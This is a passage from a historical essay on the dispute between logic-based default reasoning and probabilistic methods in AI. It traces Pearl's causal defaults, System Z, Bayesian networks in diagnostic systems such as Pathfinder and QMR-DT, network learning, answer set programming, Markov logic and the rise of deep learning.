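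Others accepted McDermott's criticism but thought he had drawn the wrong conclusion from it or had not gone far enough. *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology* (Doyle 1987) treats reasoning as an activity and a default as a preference for making a certain assumption, which may be rational even though it is not deductive. *Searching Beyond Reason* (Bobrow and Stefik 1987) compares McDermott to a child who has stopped believing in Santa Claus but would like to be proved wrong. *Metacritique of Mcdermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (Hewitt 1986) treats inconsistency as a deeper problem than the limits of deduction. One small theory may imply that a nuclear plant is safe and another that it is not, and deduction cannot choose between them. Hewitt proposes debate and negotiation instead. Neither he nor Doyle suggests replacing logic with probability, so the logicists' difficulties did not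 automatically help the probabilists.

### General rules and conflicting evidence

McCarthy argued that everyday reasoning about the physical world has to manage without quantities or a precise theory. Someone who drops a barometer from a roof and times its fall can calculate the building's height with a formula, but needs common sense to see that the formula applies. Cheeseman agreed that people estimate probabilities badly, and concluded that designers should build programs without people's biases. The two were partly answering different questions, since McCarthy was concerned with what a program can find out and Cheeseman with what it should do with the information.

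The logicists had the stronger argument about general knowledge in the 1980s. Cheeseman could reply that a probability can be attached to any formula of first-order logic, including one with "every" or "some", but he gave no general method for calculating such probabilities. Pearl's networks came with efficient methods, but each network had a fixed list of variables. A network built for Holmes's alarm could not be used for the house next door, which needed its own network, with a different graph if that house had three neighbours. McCarthy predicted that anyone who devised a formalism for general common-sense knowledge would end up reintroducing most of logic.

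The probabilists had the stronger case on conflicting evidence. A logical proof needs only one line of reasoning from the premises to the conclusion, whereas calculating a probability requires taking account of every line that bears on it. A method without numbers may be able to rank the possibilities, but Cheeseman pointed out that the most probable one can be very unlikely. If the leading suspect among twenty has a 0.1 probability of being guilty, the police should keep looking, which they could not tell from a ranking alone.

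Probabilities for the individual rules are not enough to settle a conflict either. Suppose it rains in a town on 20 percent of all days, on 90 percent of days with a low barometer, and on 10 percent of days in August. As with Nixon, these figures do not determine the chance of rain on an August day with a low barometer. We can calculate it if the barometer and the month are conditionally independent given whether it rains. The odds of rain start at 1 to 4, the low barometer multiplies them by 36, and the month multiplies them by 4/9, which gives odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 0.8. This answer depends on the independence assumption as much as on the percentages.

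### Causal and evidential defaults

Some conflicts between defaults depend on the direction of cause and effect. McCarthy discusses an example of Lifschitz's in which a robot tries to put block A on block B, and then block B on block C. Normally a block can be moved unless another block is on top of it. One expects the first move to succeed and make the second impossible. But in another minimal model, the first move fails for no reason and the second succeeds. McCarthy noticed that his axioms were symmetrical between the two moves, so their logical content could not favour either outcome. He concluded that either the direction in which an "if-then" sentence is written would have to matter, or the notation would have to represent causality explicitly.

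*Embracing Causality in Default Reasoning* (Pearl, 1988), a revision of *Embracing Causality in Formal Reasoning* (1987), proposed such a notation. Pearl divided default rules into causal rules, such as "fire causes smoke", and evidential rules, such as "smoke is evidence of fire". He argued that a program draws wrong conclusions if it chains rules together without distinguishing the two kinds.

Suppose a program has the evidential rule that a child who can read is typically over seven. If it learns that Joe can recite Shakespeare, it should infer that he can read and is therefore probably over seven. If it learns instead that Joe's father is a professor of English, it may again infer that Joe can read, but it has no reason to conclude that he is over seven. In default logic the two cases have the same form. Adding an exception for the children of English professors would not solve the problem.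 If a test showed that Joe reads like a ten-year-old, the program should conclude that he is over seven whatever his father's job, and the exception would block that conclusion.

Pearl's solution was to record how the program had arrived at each belief:

| Why the program believes P | Rule "P causes Q" | Rule "P is evidence for Q" |
|---|---|---|
| It observed P or inferred it by an evidential rule | Expect Q | Believe Q on evidence |
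| It only expects P, by a causal rule | Expect Q | Do not apply the rule |

Pearl removed one of the four steps that ordinary chaining allows. The father's profession supports only an expectation that Joe can read, so the rule about age does not apply.

Pearl hoped that causal rules could also replace long lists of exceptions. If a car does not start, the battery is probably dead, unless the starter has burned out, the tank is empty, or someone has removed the spark plugs. People do not store such a list with the rule. They recognize that any of these would cause the failure and so explain it without a dead battery. A phone call from the owner's wife saying that the car won't start also implies the failure, but the call is evidence of the failure rather than a cause, so the battery is still probably dead.

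Bayesian networks reproduce this explaining away, and Pearl did not see how to reproduce it fully without some measure of strength. Missing spark plugs are enough to explain why a car does not start. Old spark plugs make a failure somewhat more likely, but if the car fails to start, the battery may still be dead. Missing and old plugs are both causes of failure, so a program that records only the direction of each rule must treat them alike. Pearl thought that even a rough grading of rules by strength would capture most of the benefit.

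Logicists later took up the point about causality. *Computational Intelligence* (Poole, Mackworth and Goebel, 1998) describes a method in which the designer writes rules only from causes to effects. The program predicts with defaults and explains an observation by looking for assumptions that would imply it. *Causal Default Reasoning* (Geffner, 1994) uses ideas from Bayesian networks to explain why people prefer some causal defaults to others. According to *Default Logic as a Species of Causal Reasoning* (Bochman, 2023), Reiter's logic can be translated into a causal calculus and back.

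### Defaults as probabilities close to 1

Pearl and his student Hector Geffner also looked for a way to give default rules a probabilistic meaning without asking anyone for numbers. Pearl reviewed such attempts in *Probabilistic Semantics for Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (1989). Reading "birds fly" as "at least 90 percent of birds fly" does not work well, because when two conclusions each have a probability of 0.9, the probability that both are true may be only 0.8. The philosopher Ernest Adams had already developed a logic of conditionals that avoids this problem by treating the probability of each rule as arbitrarily close to 1. A conclusion follows from a set of rules if its probability must approach 1 as the probabilities of all the rules do.

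This reading gives specificity without any additional machinery. Suppose that birds typically fly, penguins are typically birds, and penguins typically do not fly, and that each rule fails with probability at most ε. Then

P(flies | penguin and bird) ≤ P(flies | penguin) / P(bird | penguin) ≤ ε / (1 − ε)

If ε is 0.01, something that is both a penguin and a bird flies with probability at most about 0.01, and this bound approaches zero as ε does. The program therefore concludes that Tweety the penguin does not fly, without anyone having to rewrite the rule about birds. The same three rules also imply that birds are typically not penguins, which Reiter and Criscuolo's designer had to add by hand.

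The lottery paradox becomes a contradiction that a program can detect. If one of a million tickets must win, at least one ticket has a chance of one in a million or more, so the probabilities that the individual tickets lose cannot all be arbitrarily close to 1. This prevents the program from inferring that no ticket will win, but it also means that a designer cannot state all million rules together, even though each seems perfectly safe.

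A more serious limitation is that the method supports very few conclusions. Suppose that birds typically fly and that Tweety is a red bird. It doesn't follow that Tweety flies, because red birds could be exceptions, as penguins are. If one bird in a thousand is red, and all birds except the red ones fly, the probability that a bird flies is 0.999, and it approaches 1 as red birds become rarer. To conclude that Tweety flies, the program needs the further assumption that colour is irrelevant to flight.

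In default logic, one can conclude that Tweety, a red bird, flies, because nothing in the facts or rules contradicts it. The consistency check in effect treats every property as irrelevant unless the facts or rules connect it with the conclusion. Reiter's logic therefore implicitly relied on something like an independence assumption. That assumption fails for penguins, since being a penguin is relevant to flight, so the designer has to intervene.

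Pearl's System Z, published in 1990, adds an assumption of irrelevance while keeping specificity. The program ranks the rules. A rule has rank 0 if some situation fits both its "if" and its "then" without violating any other rule. "Birds fly" has rank 0 because an ordinary flying bird violates nothing. The two penguin rules don't have rank 0 because every penguin violates at least one of the three rules. The program then sets the rank-0 rules aside and repeats the test on the rest, so the penguin rules get rank 1. A situation has rank 0 if it violates no rule. Otherwise, its rank is one more than that of the highest-ranked rule it violates.

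| Situation | Violated rule | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Red bird, not a penguin, flies | none | 0 |
| Red bird, not a penguin, does not fly | birds fly | 1 |
| Penguin, a bird, does not fly | birds fly | 1 |
| Penguin, a bird, flies | penguins do not fly | 2 |

The program infers whatever is true in all the lowest-ranked situations that fit its facts. It therefore infers that a red bird flies and that a penguin does not.

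System Z is still too cautious about exceptional classes. Suppose the designer adds that birds typically have wings. A flightless penguin with wings violates only the rule about flight, while a flightless penguin without wings also violates the rule about wings. But both rules have rank 0, so both situations have rank 1, and the program cannot conclude that penguins have wings.

Goldszmidt, Morris and Pearl avoided this by combining probabilities close to 1 with maximum entropy, in work published in full in 1993. Their system assigns a penalty to each violated rule and adds the penalties up. A flightless penguin has a penalty of 1 if it has wings and 2 if it does not, so the program concludes that it has wings. Maximum entropy also solves the problem of the red bird. If the only information is that 99 percent of birds fly, the maximum-entropy distribution makes flight conditionally independent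 of colour given that the animal is a bird, so 99 percent of red birds fly too. Goldszmidt and Pearl (1996), in *Qualitative probabilities for default reasoning, belief revision, and causal modeling*, later let designers give rules different levels of firmness.

However, maximum entropy does not always produce the independences that people expect. Suppose a lamp lights half the time when both of its switches are on, and never otherwise, and nothing else is known about the switches. Maximum entropy gives a probability of 0.4 to both switches being on and 0.2 to each of the other three combinations, because the lamp's behaviour is uncertain only when both are on. Each switch is then on with probability 0.6, but learning that one is on raises the probability for the other to 0.67. Yet the way the lamp works is no reason to think that the switches were set in coordination. A Bayesian network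 with arrows from the switches to the lamp, and none between the switches, keeps them independent until someone observes the lamp.

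## Bayesian networks in working systems, 1989 to 2000

By 1990 researchers had a theory of Bayesian networks and algorithms for using them, but had tested them mostly on small examples. Pathfinder, a program for diagnosing lymph node diseases, is among the best-documented larger tests. Its developers tried several of the competing methods in turn.

### Pathfinder

*Toward Normative Expert Systems* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1992) describes Pathfinder, a project that began in 1983 at Stanford and the University of Southern California. Pathfinder covers more than 60 diseases and over 130 features, most of which a pathologist sees through a microscope. Diagnosis is difficult, and in one study of nearly 9,000 lymphomas, specialists had to change up to 65 percent of general pathologists' diagnoses of certain diseases.

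The first version used logical rules and ignored uncertainty. It asked its questions in a fixed order, so many were irrelevant to the diseases still under consideration. The team next considered fuzzy logic, but found that experts disagreed about what the vague terms meant. One expert called a certain abnormal cell "rare" if a section contained up to five, and another if it contained up to ten. The experts easily agreed on definitions, which made fuzzy logic unnecessary. The second version used a simple form of Dempster-Shafer theory, and Bharat Nathwani, the pathologist who supplied the medical knowledge, was satisfied with it. The programmers then switched to simple Bayes without telling him, using numbers he had already given them. After a few cases, he asked what they had done to the program and said it was fantastic.

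Heckerman (1988), in *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods*, repeated the comparison formally. He gave the same probabilities to simple Bayes, a method close to MYCIN's and the Dempster-Shafer method. Simple Bayes and the MYCIN-like method each chose the diagnosis that best fitted Nathwani's judgment in 17 of 24 cases, and the Dempster-Shafer method did so in 12. Nathwani also rated the probabilities from simple Bayes above those from the MYCIN-like method, though the statistical evidence for this difference is weaker. Heckerman excluded two other cases in which Nathwani found the list of features confusing and both of the better methods gave every disease a probability of zero. Including them could have narrowed the gap.

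The rival methods also relied on the independence assumptions of simple Bayes. By 1992 researchers had shown that this form of Dempster-Shafer theory and the scoring scheme of QMR, another medical program, depend on the same strong assumptions as MYCIN's arithmetic.

Simple Bayes's assumption that findings are independent given the disease also fails for lymph nodes. In some diseases, for example, abundant follicles make it much more likely that the sinuses between them are damaged. The team therefore built a Bayesian network that included such dependences. *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder* (Heckerman and Nathwani, 1991) compared it with the simple Bayes version on 53 cases.

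| | Simple Bayes | Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities the program uses | 16,620 | 74,854 |
| Probabilities the expert supplied | 16,620 | 13,736 |
| Time to build | about 48 hours | about 85 hours |
| Expert's average rating (0 to 10) | 7.99 | 8.94 |
| Diagnoses that matched the standard | 47 of 53 | 50 of 53 |
| Average loss per case, in micromorts | 340 | 16 |

The network used more than four times as many probabilities, but Nathwani supplied fewer of them because he could group diseases in which a feature was equally likely. The loss measures how much worse off a patient would be with the program's diagnosis than with the best available one. A micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of death. Nathwani valued one at $20, so the network was worth about $6,000 a case to a patient with his preferences. This figure depends on a few errors, six against three, and a difference that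 large would arise by chance about 8 percent of the time. The evidence for the difference in ratings is much stronger.

Better modelling of dependence explains only part of the improvement. Nathwani rated the network much higher in 12 cases, but the pathologist had entered features that depended on each other in only three of them. In five, the graph had helped Nathwani give better estimates. He could estimate how often the cytoplasm has a certain colour in a given disease separately for each type of cell, instead of averaging over the types in his head. Other gains came from the grouping method, or from what he had learned since building the first version.

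Heckerman and Nathwani conclude that the network was at least as accurate as Nathwani. The design can't really support this, since the standard was his own judgment of the same list of features. They had a good reason for choosing it, because in an earlier study that used the patient's true disease as the standard, a non-specialist's mistakes in recognizing features had hidden any difference between the two programs. But the trial therefore measures how well a program combines evidence, not how often patients get the right diagnosis. About 200 pathologists were using a commercial version, Intellipath, by 1992.

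### QMR-DT and MUNIN

Pathfinder's designers could assume that a lymph node has only one disease, but patients in general medicine often have several. *Probabilistic Diagnosis Using a Reformulation of the INTERNIST-1/QMR Knowledge Base* (Shwe, Middleton and colleagues, 1991) converted a knowledge base that represented more than 20 person-years of work into a network called QMR-DT. It has 534 diseases, 4,040 findings and 40,740 arrows, all of which run from a disease to a finding. With the noisy-OR pattern, the network needs about 45,000 numbers: one for each arrow, a base rate for each disease, and a "leak" probability for each finding, which is the chance that the finding appears when none of the listed diseases has caused it.

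Shwe and colleagues list assumptions in the QMR-DT network that they knew were wrong. The network has no arrows between diseases, so it treats heart failure as independent of a narrowed aortic valve, even though the narrowed valve makes heart failure far more likely. It also treats constipation and muscle weakness as conditionally independent given an overactive parathyroid gland, although both result from the raised calcium that the gland causes. MYCIN's developers had argued about such assumptions by email, but a physician could find QMR-DT's by looking at the graph.

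In the second part of the QMR-DT study, Middleton, Shwe and colleagues (1991) ran QMR and the network on 23 teaching cases with one disease each and found no significant difference in how high the two programs ranked the correct disease. Heckerman had written in *A Tractable Inference Algorithm for Diagnosing Multiple Diseases* (1989) that the network might significantly outperform QMR. QMR took 5 to 20 seconds per case, while the network's simulation took 94 minutes on average. Both programs were handicapped, QMR because the trial did not allow the interactive use it was meant for, and the network because it relied on an older and poorer vocabulary of findings.

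Heckerman and Shwe (1993), in *Diagnosis of Multiple Faults*, isolated the effect of the independence assumptions. They took the probabilities from QMR-DT and used them in three models that differed only in those assumptions, on 20 difficult hospital cases with diagnoses confirmed at autopsy. In the first case the patient had four diseases:

| Model | How diseases compete to explain a finding | Diseases with a probability above 0.5 |
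|---|---|---|
| Network with noisy-OR | partly | 5 |
| MYCIN-like model | not at all | 43 of the network's top 50 |
| Simple Bayes | completely, since only one can be present | 0 |

The MYCIN-like model evaluates each disease separately, so one disease never explains away the evidence for another. The network agreed best with the autopsies overall, but in three cases it ranked the correct disease 74th, 116th and 212th.

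MUNIN, which Steen Andreassen and colleagues began developing in Denmark in the 1980s, interprets electrical recordings from muscles and nerves. The full network has 1,041 variables and 1,397 arrows, and unlike QMR-DT it has many layers, from diseases through their effects on nerves and muscles to the measurements. It also has many loops. Work on MUNIN was one of the main reasons for developing junction trees, and in 1989 members of the project founded the company Hugin to sell software based on junction trees.

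### Troubleshooting and Lumiere

Heckerman, Horvitz and their colleague Jack Breese moved to Microsoft in the early 1990s. Windows 95 included a troubleshooter for printing problems that used Bayesian networks. In 1995, Heckerman, Breese and Koos Rommelse published a rule for choosing what the user of such a program should try next. If there is exactly one fault and the costs of the repairs do not depend on their order, the plan with the lowest average cost is to divide each repair's probability of success by its cost and try the repairs in order, starting with the highest result.

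Suppose a faulty driver is the cause with probability 0.6 and takes ten minutes to reinstall, while a loose cable is the cause with probability 0.2 and takes one minute to check. The ratios of probability to minutes are 0.06 and 0.2, so the user should check the cable first. The two steps then take 1 + 0.8 × 10 = 9 minutes on average, compared with 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 10.4 minutes in the other order. A program that ranked the causes only by probability would start with the driver.

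In the Lumiere project, which began in 1993, Horvitz and colleagues used a Bayesian network to infer from Excel users' actions what they were trying to do and whether they wanted help. The work led to the Office Assistant, the animated paperclip in Office 97. In a 1998 paper, the researchers reported that the product left out the lasting profile of each user and the calculation of whether an offer of help was worth the interruption. The paperclip's unpopularity is therefore poor evidence against Bayesian networks.

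### How precise the probabilities need to be

McCarthy and Hayes's old objection became pressing again with large networks, because experts had guessed most of the probabilities in them. Pradhan, Henrion and colleagues (1996), in *The sensitivity of belief networks to imprecise probabilities*, tested how much this mattered in networks for diagnosing liver and bile diseases. They added large random errors to the probabilities and tried very different ways of converting an expert's verbal frequencies into numbers. Both changes reduced diagnostic performance only modestly. Replacing four grades of severity with "present" and "absent" had no significant effect.

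Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues (1996) describe the design and try to explain the results in *Why is diagnosis using belief networks insensitive to imprecision in probabilities?* They used three networks with 42, 146 and 245 variables, and multiplied the odds corresponding to each probability by a random factor. The lowest of their three noise levels typically multiplied or divided the odds by about 10, which can turn a probability of 0.8 into 0.98 or 0.29. They made 270 noisy networks and ran the test cases on each. Errors in the link between a disease and a finding harmed diagnosis the most. On average, these errors weaken the evidence, so the program tends to miss diseases that are present.

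One reason for the small effect is that with many findings, the probability of a disease is often close to 0 or 1, and moderate errors do not move it far. A less reassuring reason is that Henrion and colleagues measured performance by the average probability that a network gave to the truth, which can miss such errors. Suppose a disease is present in 70 percent of cases with certain findings. A program that always answers 0.7 scores 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. A program that answers 1 half the time and 0.4 the other half, at random, also scores 0.58, though its answers are clearly worse. Average squared error would separate them, at 0.21 for the first program and 0.30 for the second.

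Henrion and colleagues also assumed that the graph was right. They needed thousands of test cases, so they generated them from the full network, which was also the source of the three smaller ones. The cases therefore satisfied the network's independence assumptions, which real patients might not. The errors were also random and unrelated to each other, while an expert's errors may all be in the same direction. Kipersztok and Wang (2001), in *Another look at sensitivity of Bayesian networks to imprecise probabilities*, criticized both the measure and the extreme noise levels, and found that some networks for diagnosing aircraft faults were more sensitive than people had believed.

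Another experiment went further by replacing exact probabilities with their orders of magnitude. It used Goldszmidt and Pearl's kappa calculus, which grew out of the work on defaults as probabilities close to 1. *An Experimental Comparison of Numerical and Qualitative Probabilistic Reasoning* (Henrion, Provan and colleagues, 1994) applied the calculus to a network for diagnosing why a car will not start. In 116 test cases, it gave the true fault about as much probability as the full numbers did when the faults' average prior probability was no more than about 0.03. It did clearly worse when the average was 0.09. *On the Relation between Kappa Calculus and Probabilistic Reasoning* (Darwiche and Goldszmidt, 1994) found in its example that the two methods ranked the faults in the same order, as long as the simplified network kept every causal relation in the original.

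McCarthy and Hayes were therefore right that people seldom have precise probabilities, but rough ones are often enough to diagnose rare faults with a good graph. The printer troubleshooter, however, needs probabilities accurate enough to compare with costs, and order-of-magnitude estimates would not always show which repair to try first.

### Learning networks from data

In 1992 Gregory Cooper and Edward Herskovits published a method for finding the graph itself from records of past cases. It scores a graph by how probable the records are if the graph is right, averaged over all the probabilities that its tables might contain. For yes/no variables with no missing data, and with all table entries equally likely beforehand, each row of a variable's table contributes the factor

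(number of yes)! × (number of no)! / (number of cases + 1)!

where 5! means 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. The score is the product of these factors, times the prior probability of the graph.

Suppose there are records of ten patients, five with a disease and five without. Four of the patients with the disease have a fever, and so does one of those without it. If the network has no arrow from disease to fever, the fever table has one row, with five patients who have a fever and five who don't, and its factor is 5! × 5! / 11! = 1/2,772. With the arrow, the table has two rows, and the product of their factors is (4! × 1! / 6!) × (1! × 4! / 6!) = 1/900. This is about three times as large, so the records are evidence for the arrow by about 3 to 1.

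Suppose instead that four patients have the disease and six don't, and that half of each group has a fever. The graph without the arrow still scores 1/2,772, but the graph with it scores only 1/4,200. An unnecessary arrow lowers the score because it spreads the same records over more rows, so the method does not need a separate penalty for complicated graphs.

Trying every graph is impossible, since ten variables already allow about 4 × 10^18 graphs. Cooper and Herskovits asked the user to put the variables in order, with causes before effects. Because the score has a separate factor for each variable, their program, K2, could then choose each variable's parents separately. It started with no parents and kept adding the earlier variable that raised the score most, until no addition raised it.

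They tested K2 on ALARM, a network with 37 variables and 46 arrows that other researchers had built for monitoring patients under anaesthesia. From 10,000 simulated cases, K2 recovered 45 of the 46 arrows and wrongly added one. The cases gave little support for the arrow it missed. The result is impressive, but the conditions were favourable because the cases were generated from a Bayesian network and had no missing values, and K2 was given a correct ordering of the variables.

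David Heckerman, Dan Geiger and David Chickering removed the need for an ordering in 1995 by using searches that add, delete or reverse one arrow at a time. Such searches can miss the best graph, and finding it is NP-hard once variables may have more than one parent. The three researchers also required that graphs implying the same independences get the same support from the data. Cooper and Herskovits's score does not guarantee this. In the second fever example, it is about 3 percent higher for an arrow from disease to fever than for one from fever to disease, although neither graph implies any independence. In the new method, an expert draws a preliminary network and decides how many imaginary cases it should count as. A thousand real cases will outweigh a network that counts as 10.

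### Turbo codes and graphs with loops

Pearl's message-passing method is exact only when no two variables have more than one path between them. Its greatest practical success came on graphs that do not meet this condition, and the engineers responsible did not know they were using it.

In 1993 Claude Berrou, Alain Glavieux and Punya Thitimajshima presented turbo codes, a way of sending data over noisy channels. The sender transmits the message with two sets of check bits, and computes the second set after shuffling the message. The receiver has two decoders, one for each set. The first estimates the probability that each message bit is a 1 and passes its evidence to the second, which does the same in return. Each leaves out the evidence it just received from the other. After up to 18 rounds, almost no errors remained at a signal strength within 0.7 decibels of the theoretical minimum that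 Claude Shannon derived in 1948, far closer than earlier practical codes had come.

Robert McEliece, David MacKay and Jung-Fu Cheng showed in 1998 that this procedure is Pearl's message passing. In the corresponding network, every message bit influences both sets of check bits, so the graph has many loops. Evidence about one bit can travel through the first decoder to another bit and return through the second, and the receiver then counts it again as if it were new. Shuffling makes most of these loops long, so the evidence has been combined with much other evidence by the time it returns. A decoder also only has to decide whether each bit is more likely a 0 or a 1, so overconfidence does no harm unless it changes that decision. These are reasons to expect the method to work, but McEliece and his colleagues had no proof that it would converge or give the right answer.

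In 1999 Kevin Murphy, Yair Weiss and Michael Jordan tried message passing on several networks with loops. It gave good approximations on ALARM, but on QMR-DT the probabilities oscillated and had no obvious relation to the correct ones.

### Causes of the shift

Networks with explicit independence assumptions gave better answers than methods with implicit ones, at least in the trials that held the probabilities fixed. Heckerman and Shwe's comparison is the clearest evidence, because their three models differed only in those assumptions. But QMR and QMR-DT tied, so the advantage was not universal. An explicit assumption can still be false, and on easy cases a crude method may do just as well.

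None of these trials included a program that used default logic. The closest was Pathfinder's first version, which used ordinary logical rules and which the team abandoned after an informal evaluation. The trials therefore explain much better why Bayesian networks displaced certainty factors than why they displaced default reasoning. The car experiment suggests that a method descended from work on defaults could have competed in diagnosis if it had the same graph.

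Large networks needed efficient algorithms, but efficiency cannot fully explain the shift. Simple Bayes had been fast since the 1960s without winning over AI researchers, and QMR-DT was hundreds of times slower than the program it was meant to improve on. Learning from data came too late to have started the shift. Stuart Russell, quoted in Communications of the ACM, says that leading researchers from the logical and neural-network camps adopted probability within a few years of Pearl's work, and Cooper and Herskovits's learning method appeared only in 1992. Learning from data probably did more to keep researchers using probability than to attract them to it, since a default theory had no comparable way to improve as records accumulated.

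Probabilities also made it easier to measure progress. A researcher can score a probability against what happened, or calculate how much harm a wrong diagnosis does. But people evaluated the program's advice in the MYCIN trial without doing either, so this advantage mattered mainly for comparing methods close in quality.

Cheaper computing and larger collections of data helped probabilistic methods that owed little to Pearl. In 1984 an IBM system could transcribe speech with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, but a mainframe had to work overnight on each sentence. By the late 1990s, ordinary personal computers could transcribe continuous speech. Statistical methods had entered the mainstream of language processing by about 1992, in place of handwritten rules. Communications of the ACM describes a collapse in the market for expert systems after the 1980s, which weakened faith in the older approaches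 and made room for new ones. Probabilistic methods would therefore likely have gained ground in AI without Bayesian networks, though perhaps more slowly in diagnosis and other work that relied on expert knowledge.

We cannot tell from the historical record how much each cause contributed, partly because several of them depend on the graph. Junction trees are fast only when enough arrows are missing from the graph, and K2 can choose each variable's parents separately because the joint distribution is a product of small tables. Explicit independence is the most plausible underlying cause within the work on expert systems, but faster computers and more data would have favoured probability in any case.

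## What became of both approaches after 2000

A restricted form of default logic has become a programming language that engineers use, and neural networks have taken over many tasks in which probabilistic models had once replaced rules. So although it was reasonable around 2000 to call the probabilists the winners of the dispute and the logicists the losers, neither label fits well now.

### Answer set programming

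In 1988 Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz proposed a precise meaning for logic programs that contain the word "not". About ten years later, researchers began using such programs to describe problems for a solver, and named the method answer set programming. A small example is

```
bird(tweety).  bird(pip).  penguin(pip).
flies(X) :- bird(X), not abnormal(X).
abnormal(X) :- penguin(X).
```

The symbol ":-" means "if", and "not abnormal(X)" means that nothing in the program supports the claim that X is abnormal. A solution is called a stable model, or answer set. Ren, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Solve ASP Problems?*, give the standard test for one, which for a program like this works as follows:

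1. Replace the variable X by each name in turn, here Tweety and Pip.
2. Guess a set S of statements.
3. Delete every rule with a condition "not p" where p is in S.
4. Delete the "not" conditions from the remaining rules.
5. Accept S if it is the smallest set that satisfies what is left.

Suppose S contains the three facts plus "Pip is abnormal" and "Tweety flies". Step 3 deletes the flight rule for Pip, and step 4 reduces the one for Tweety to "Tweety flies if Tweety is a bird". The remaining rules produce exactly S, so S is a stable model, and it is the only one.

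As in Reiter's definition of an extension, one guessed set is used to check every "not" condition, and the rules must then derive exactly that set. For programs of this kind, if we rewrite each rule "h if b and not c" as the default b : not c / h, the stable models correspond one for one to the extensions. The pair "p if not q" and "q if not p" has two stable models, just as the Nixon diamond has two extensions. The rule "p if not p" is Etherington's self-defeating default in another notation, and it has no stable model.

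Programmers found a use for this last defect. A self-defeating rule that applies only in an unwanted situation eliminates every candidate solution in which that situation occurs. *ASP-Bench* (Szeider 2026) illustrates this with a puzzle about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Alice says that Bob is a knave, Bob says that Alice and Charlie are of the same type, and Charlie says that Alice is a knight. One rule lets the solver make any of the three a knight, and a default makes the others knaves, which gives eight candidates. Constraints then remove every candidate in which a knight has lied or a knave has told the truth. In the only remaining candidate, Bob is a knight and the other two are knaves.

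The restricted language also makes the computation easier. To check a "not" condition, a solver looks in S, whereas default logic requires a proof of consistency. Unless the rules can conclude "p or q", deciding whether a program without variables has a stable model is NP-complete, one level below Gottlob's result for default logic. Solvers such as clingo handle many large cases with techniques from satisfiability programs. The rule about birds still covers a new bird once someone adds its name to the facts, so the logicists kept the generality they had valued most.

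Engineers built a system of this kind to plan around multiple failures in the Space Shuttle's small steering thrusters. The Italian port of Gioia Tauro used another to assign workers to teams. Spack, a program that installs scientific software on supercomputers, uses clingo to find compatible package versions. Biologists have used answer set programming to find reactions missing from draft models of an organism's metabolism. Most of these are search problems with exact rules. Szeider's benchmark of 128 problems includes "default logic" as one of seven aspects of difficulty, but there the term refers to soft constraints and preferences. These uses therefore support the logicists' formalism more than their hope of capturing common sense with it.

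Formal argumentation also grew out of nonmonotonic reasoning. In 1995, Phan Minh Dung showed how to represent much of that reasoning as a graph of arguments that attack each other. The most cautious method accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects the arguments those attack, and repeats with the ones that remain. If "Tweety is a penguin" attacks "Tweety flies", and "somebody mislabelled the cage" attacks "Tweety is a penguin", the method accepts the mislabelling argument, rejects the penguin argument and accepts that Tweety flies. The two arguments about Nixon attack each other, so the method accepts neither.

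The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists nonmonotonic logic and argumentation among the typical topics of the main conference on knowledge representation. Researchers are still developing Reiter's default logic. For example, *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) applies a variant to obligations and permissions. In this variant, adding a default rule never removes a conclusion that a credulous reasoner could already draw.

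### First-order logic with probabilities

The logicists' best objection to Bayesian networks was that each has a fixed list of variables, so the network for Holmes's house could not be used for the house next door. Markov logic, which Matthew Richardson and Pedro Domingos published in 2006, removes this limit by attaching weights to formulas of first-order logic. The probability of a possible world is proportional to e raised to the total weight of the formula instances that are true in it.

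Suppose the rule "if x is a bird, x flies" has a weight of 2.2. For a single bird, the world in which it flies has a relative probability of e^2.2, or about 9, and the world in which it does not fly has a relative probability of 1, so the bird flies with probability 0.9. Suppose a second rule, "if x is a penguin, x does not fly", has a weight of 5. A bird known to be a penguin then flies with probability e^2.2 / (e^2.2 + e^5), or about 0.06. Equal weights would give 0.5, so the penguin rule needs a larger weight to take priority. A program can learn the weights from data.

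The weights can also have odd effects when the number of individuals changes. If the only formula is "if x has flu, there is an epidemic", with a weight of 1, the probability of an epidemic is 0.59 in a model of one person and 0.98 in a model of ten, although nobody has observed a case of flu.

In probabilistic programming, the designer writes a program that makes random choices, so each run generates one possible world. A general-purpose algorithm then infers which runs could have produced the observations. A loop can generate an alarm and some neighbours for every house in a street, and the number of houses can itself be random. NET-VISA, which Nimar Arora, Stuart Russell and Erik Sudderth developed for monitoring the nuclear test ban, uses a model of this kind to infer how many seismic events occurred from the signals at many stations.

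These languages answer the objection about fixed variables, but inference is often slow or approximate. A model of friendship among 1,000 people, for example, has about a million yes/no variables. The probabilists also had to reintroduce a good deal of logic, as McCarthy had predicted. Some researchers also add defaults. In *Structure-Preserving Uncertainty Propagation in First-Order Proof Search* (2026), an exception blocks a default only in the possible worlds where the exception holds. In one example, those worlds have a total probability of 0.4, so the default still applies in the remaining worlds, which have a total probability of 0.6.

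### Deep learning and the remaining uses of graphs

In March 2012 the Association for Computing Machinery gave Pearl its 2011 Turing Award, for developing "a calculus for probabilistic and causal reasoning". According to Communications of the ACM, this ended a long period without a Turing Award for AI.

A few months later, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a deep neural network in a contest to recognize objects in photographs. The correct label was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3 percent of the images, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. Neural networks had been a marginal method until then, but within a few years they dominated image recognition, speech recognition and machine translation.

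Deep networks displaced few hand-built networks like Pathfinder, because such networks had never been common in vision or speech. The methods they replaced in vision mostly relied on image features that people had designed. Those in speech relied on hidden Markov models, a simple kind of Bayesian network in which each of a chain of unobserved states produces a sound. Researchers had chosen the structure of these models by hand and learned only the numbers from data, whereas a deep network learns most of the useful structure too.

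Language models still use probability. They calculate the probability of each next word given the words before it, and multiplying these gives the probability of a whole text. This is the chain rule that Pearl's product formula starts from, but a language model keeps every earlier word in the conditions. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a table for the word that follows ten others would need about 5 × 10^51 numbers. A neural network instead computes the probabilities from weights learned in training, which number in the billions or fewer, so it doesn't need the explicit independence assumptions that had made probability practical in 1988.

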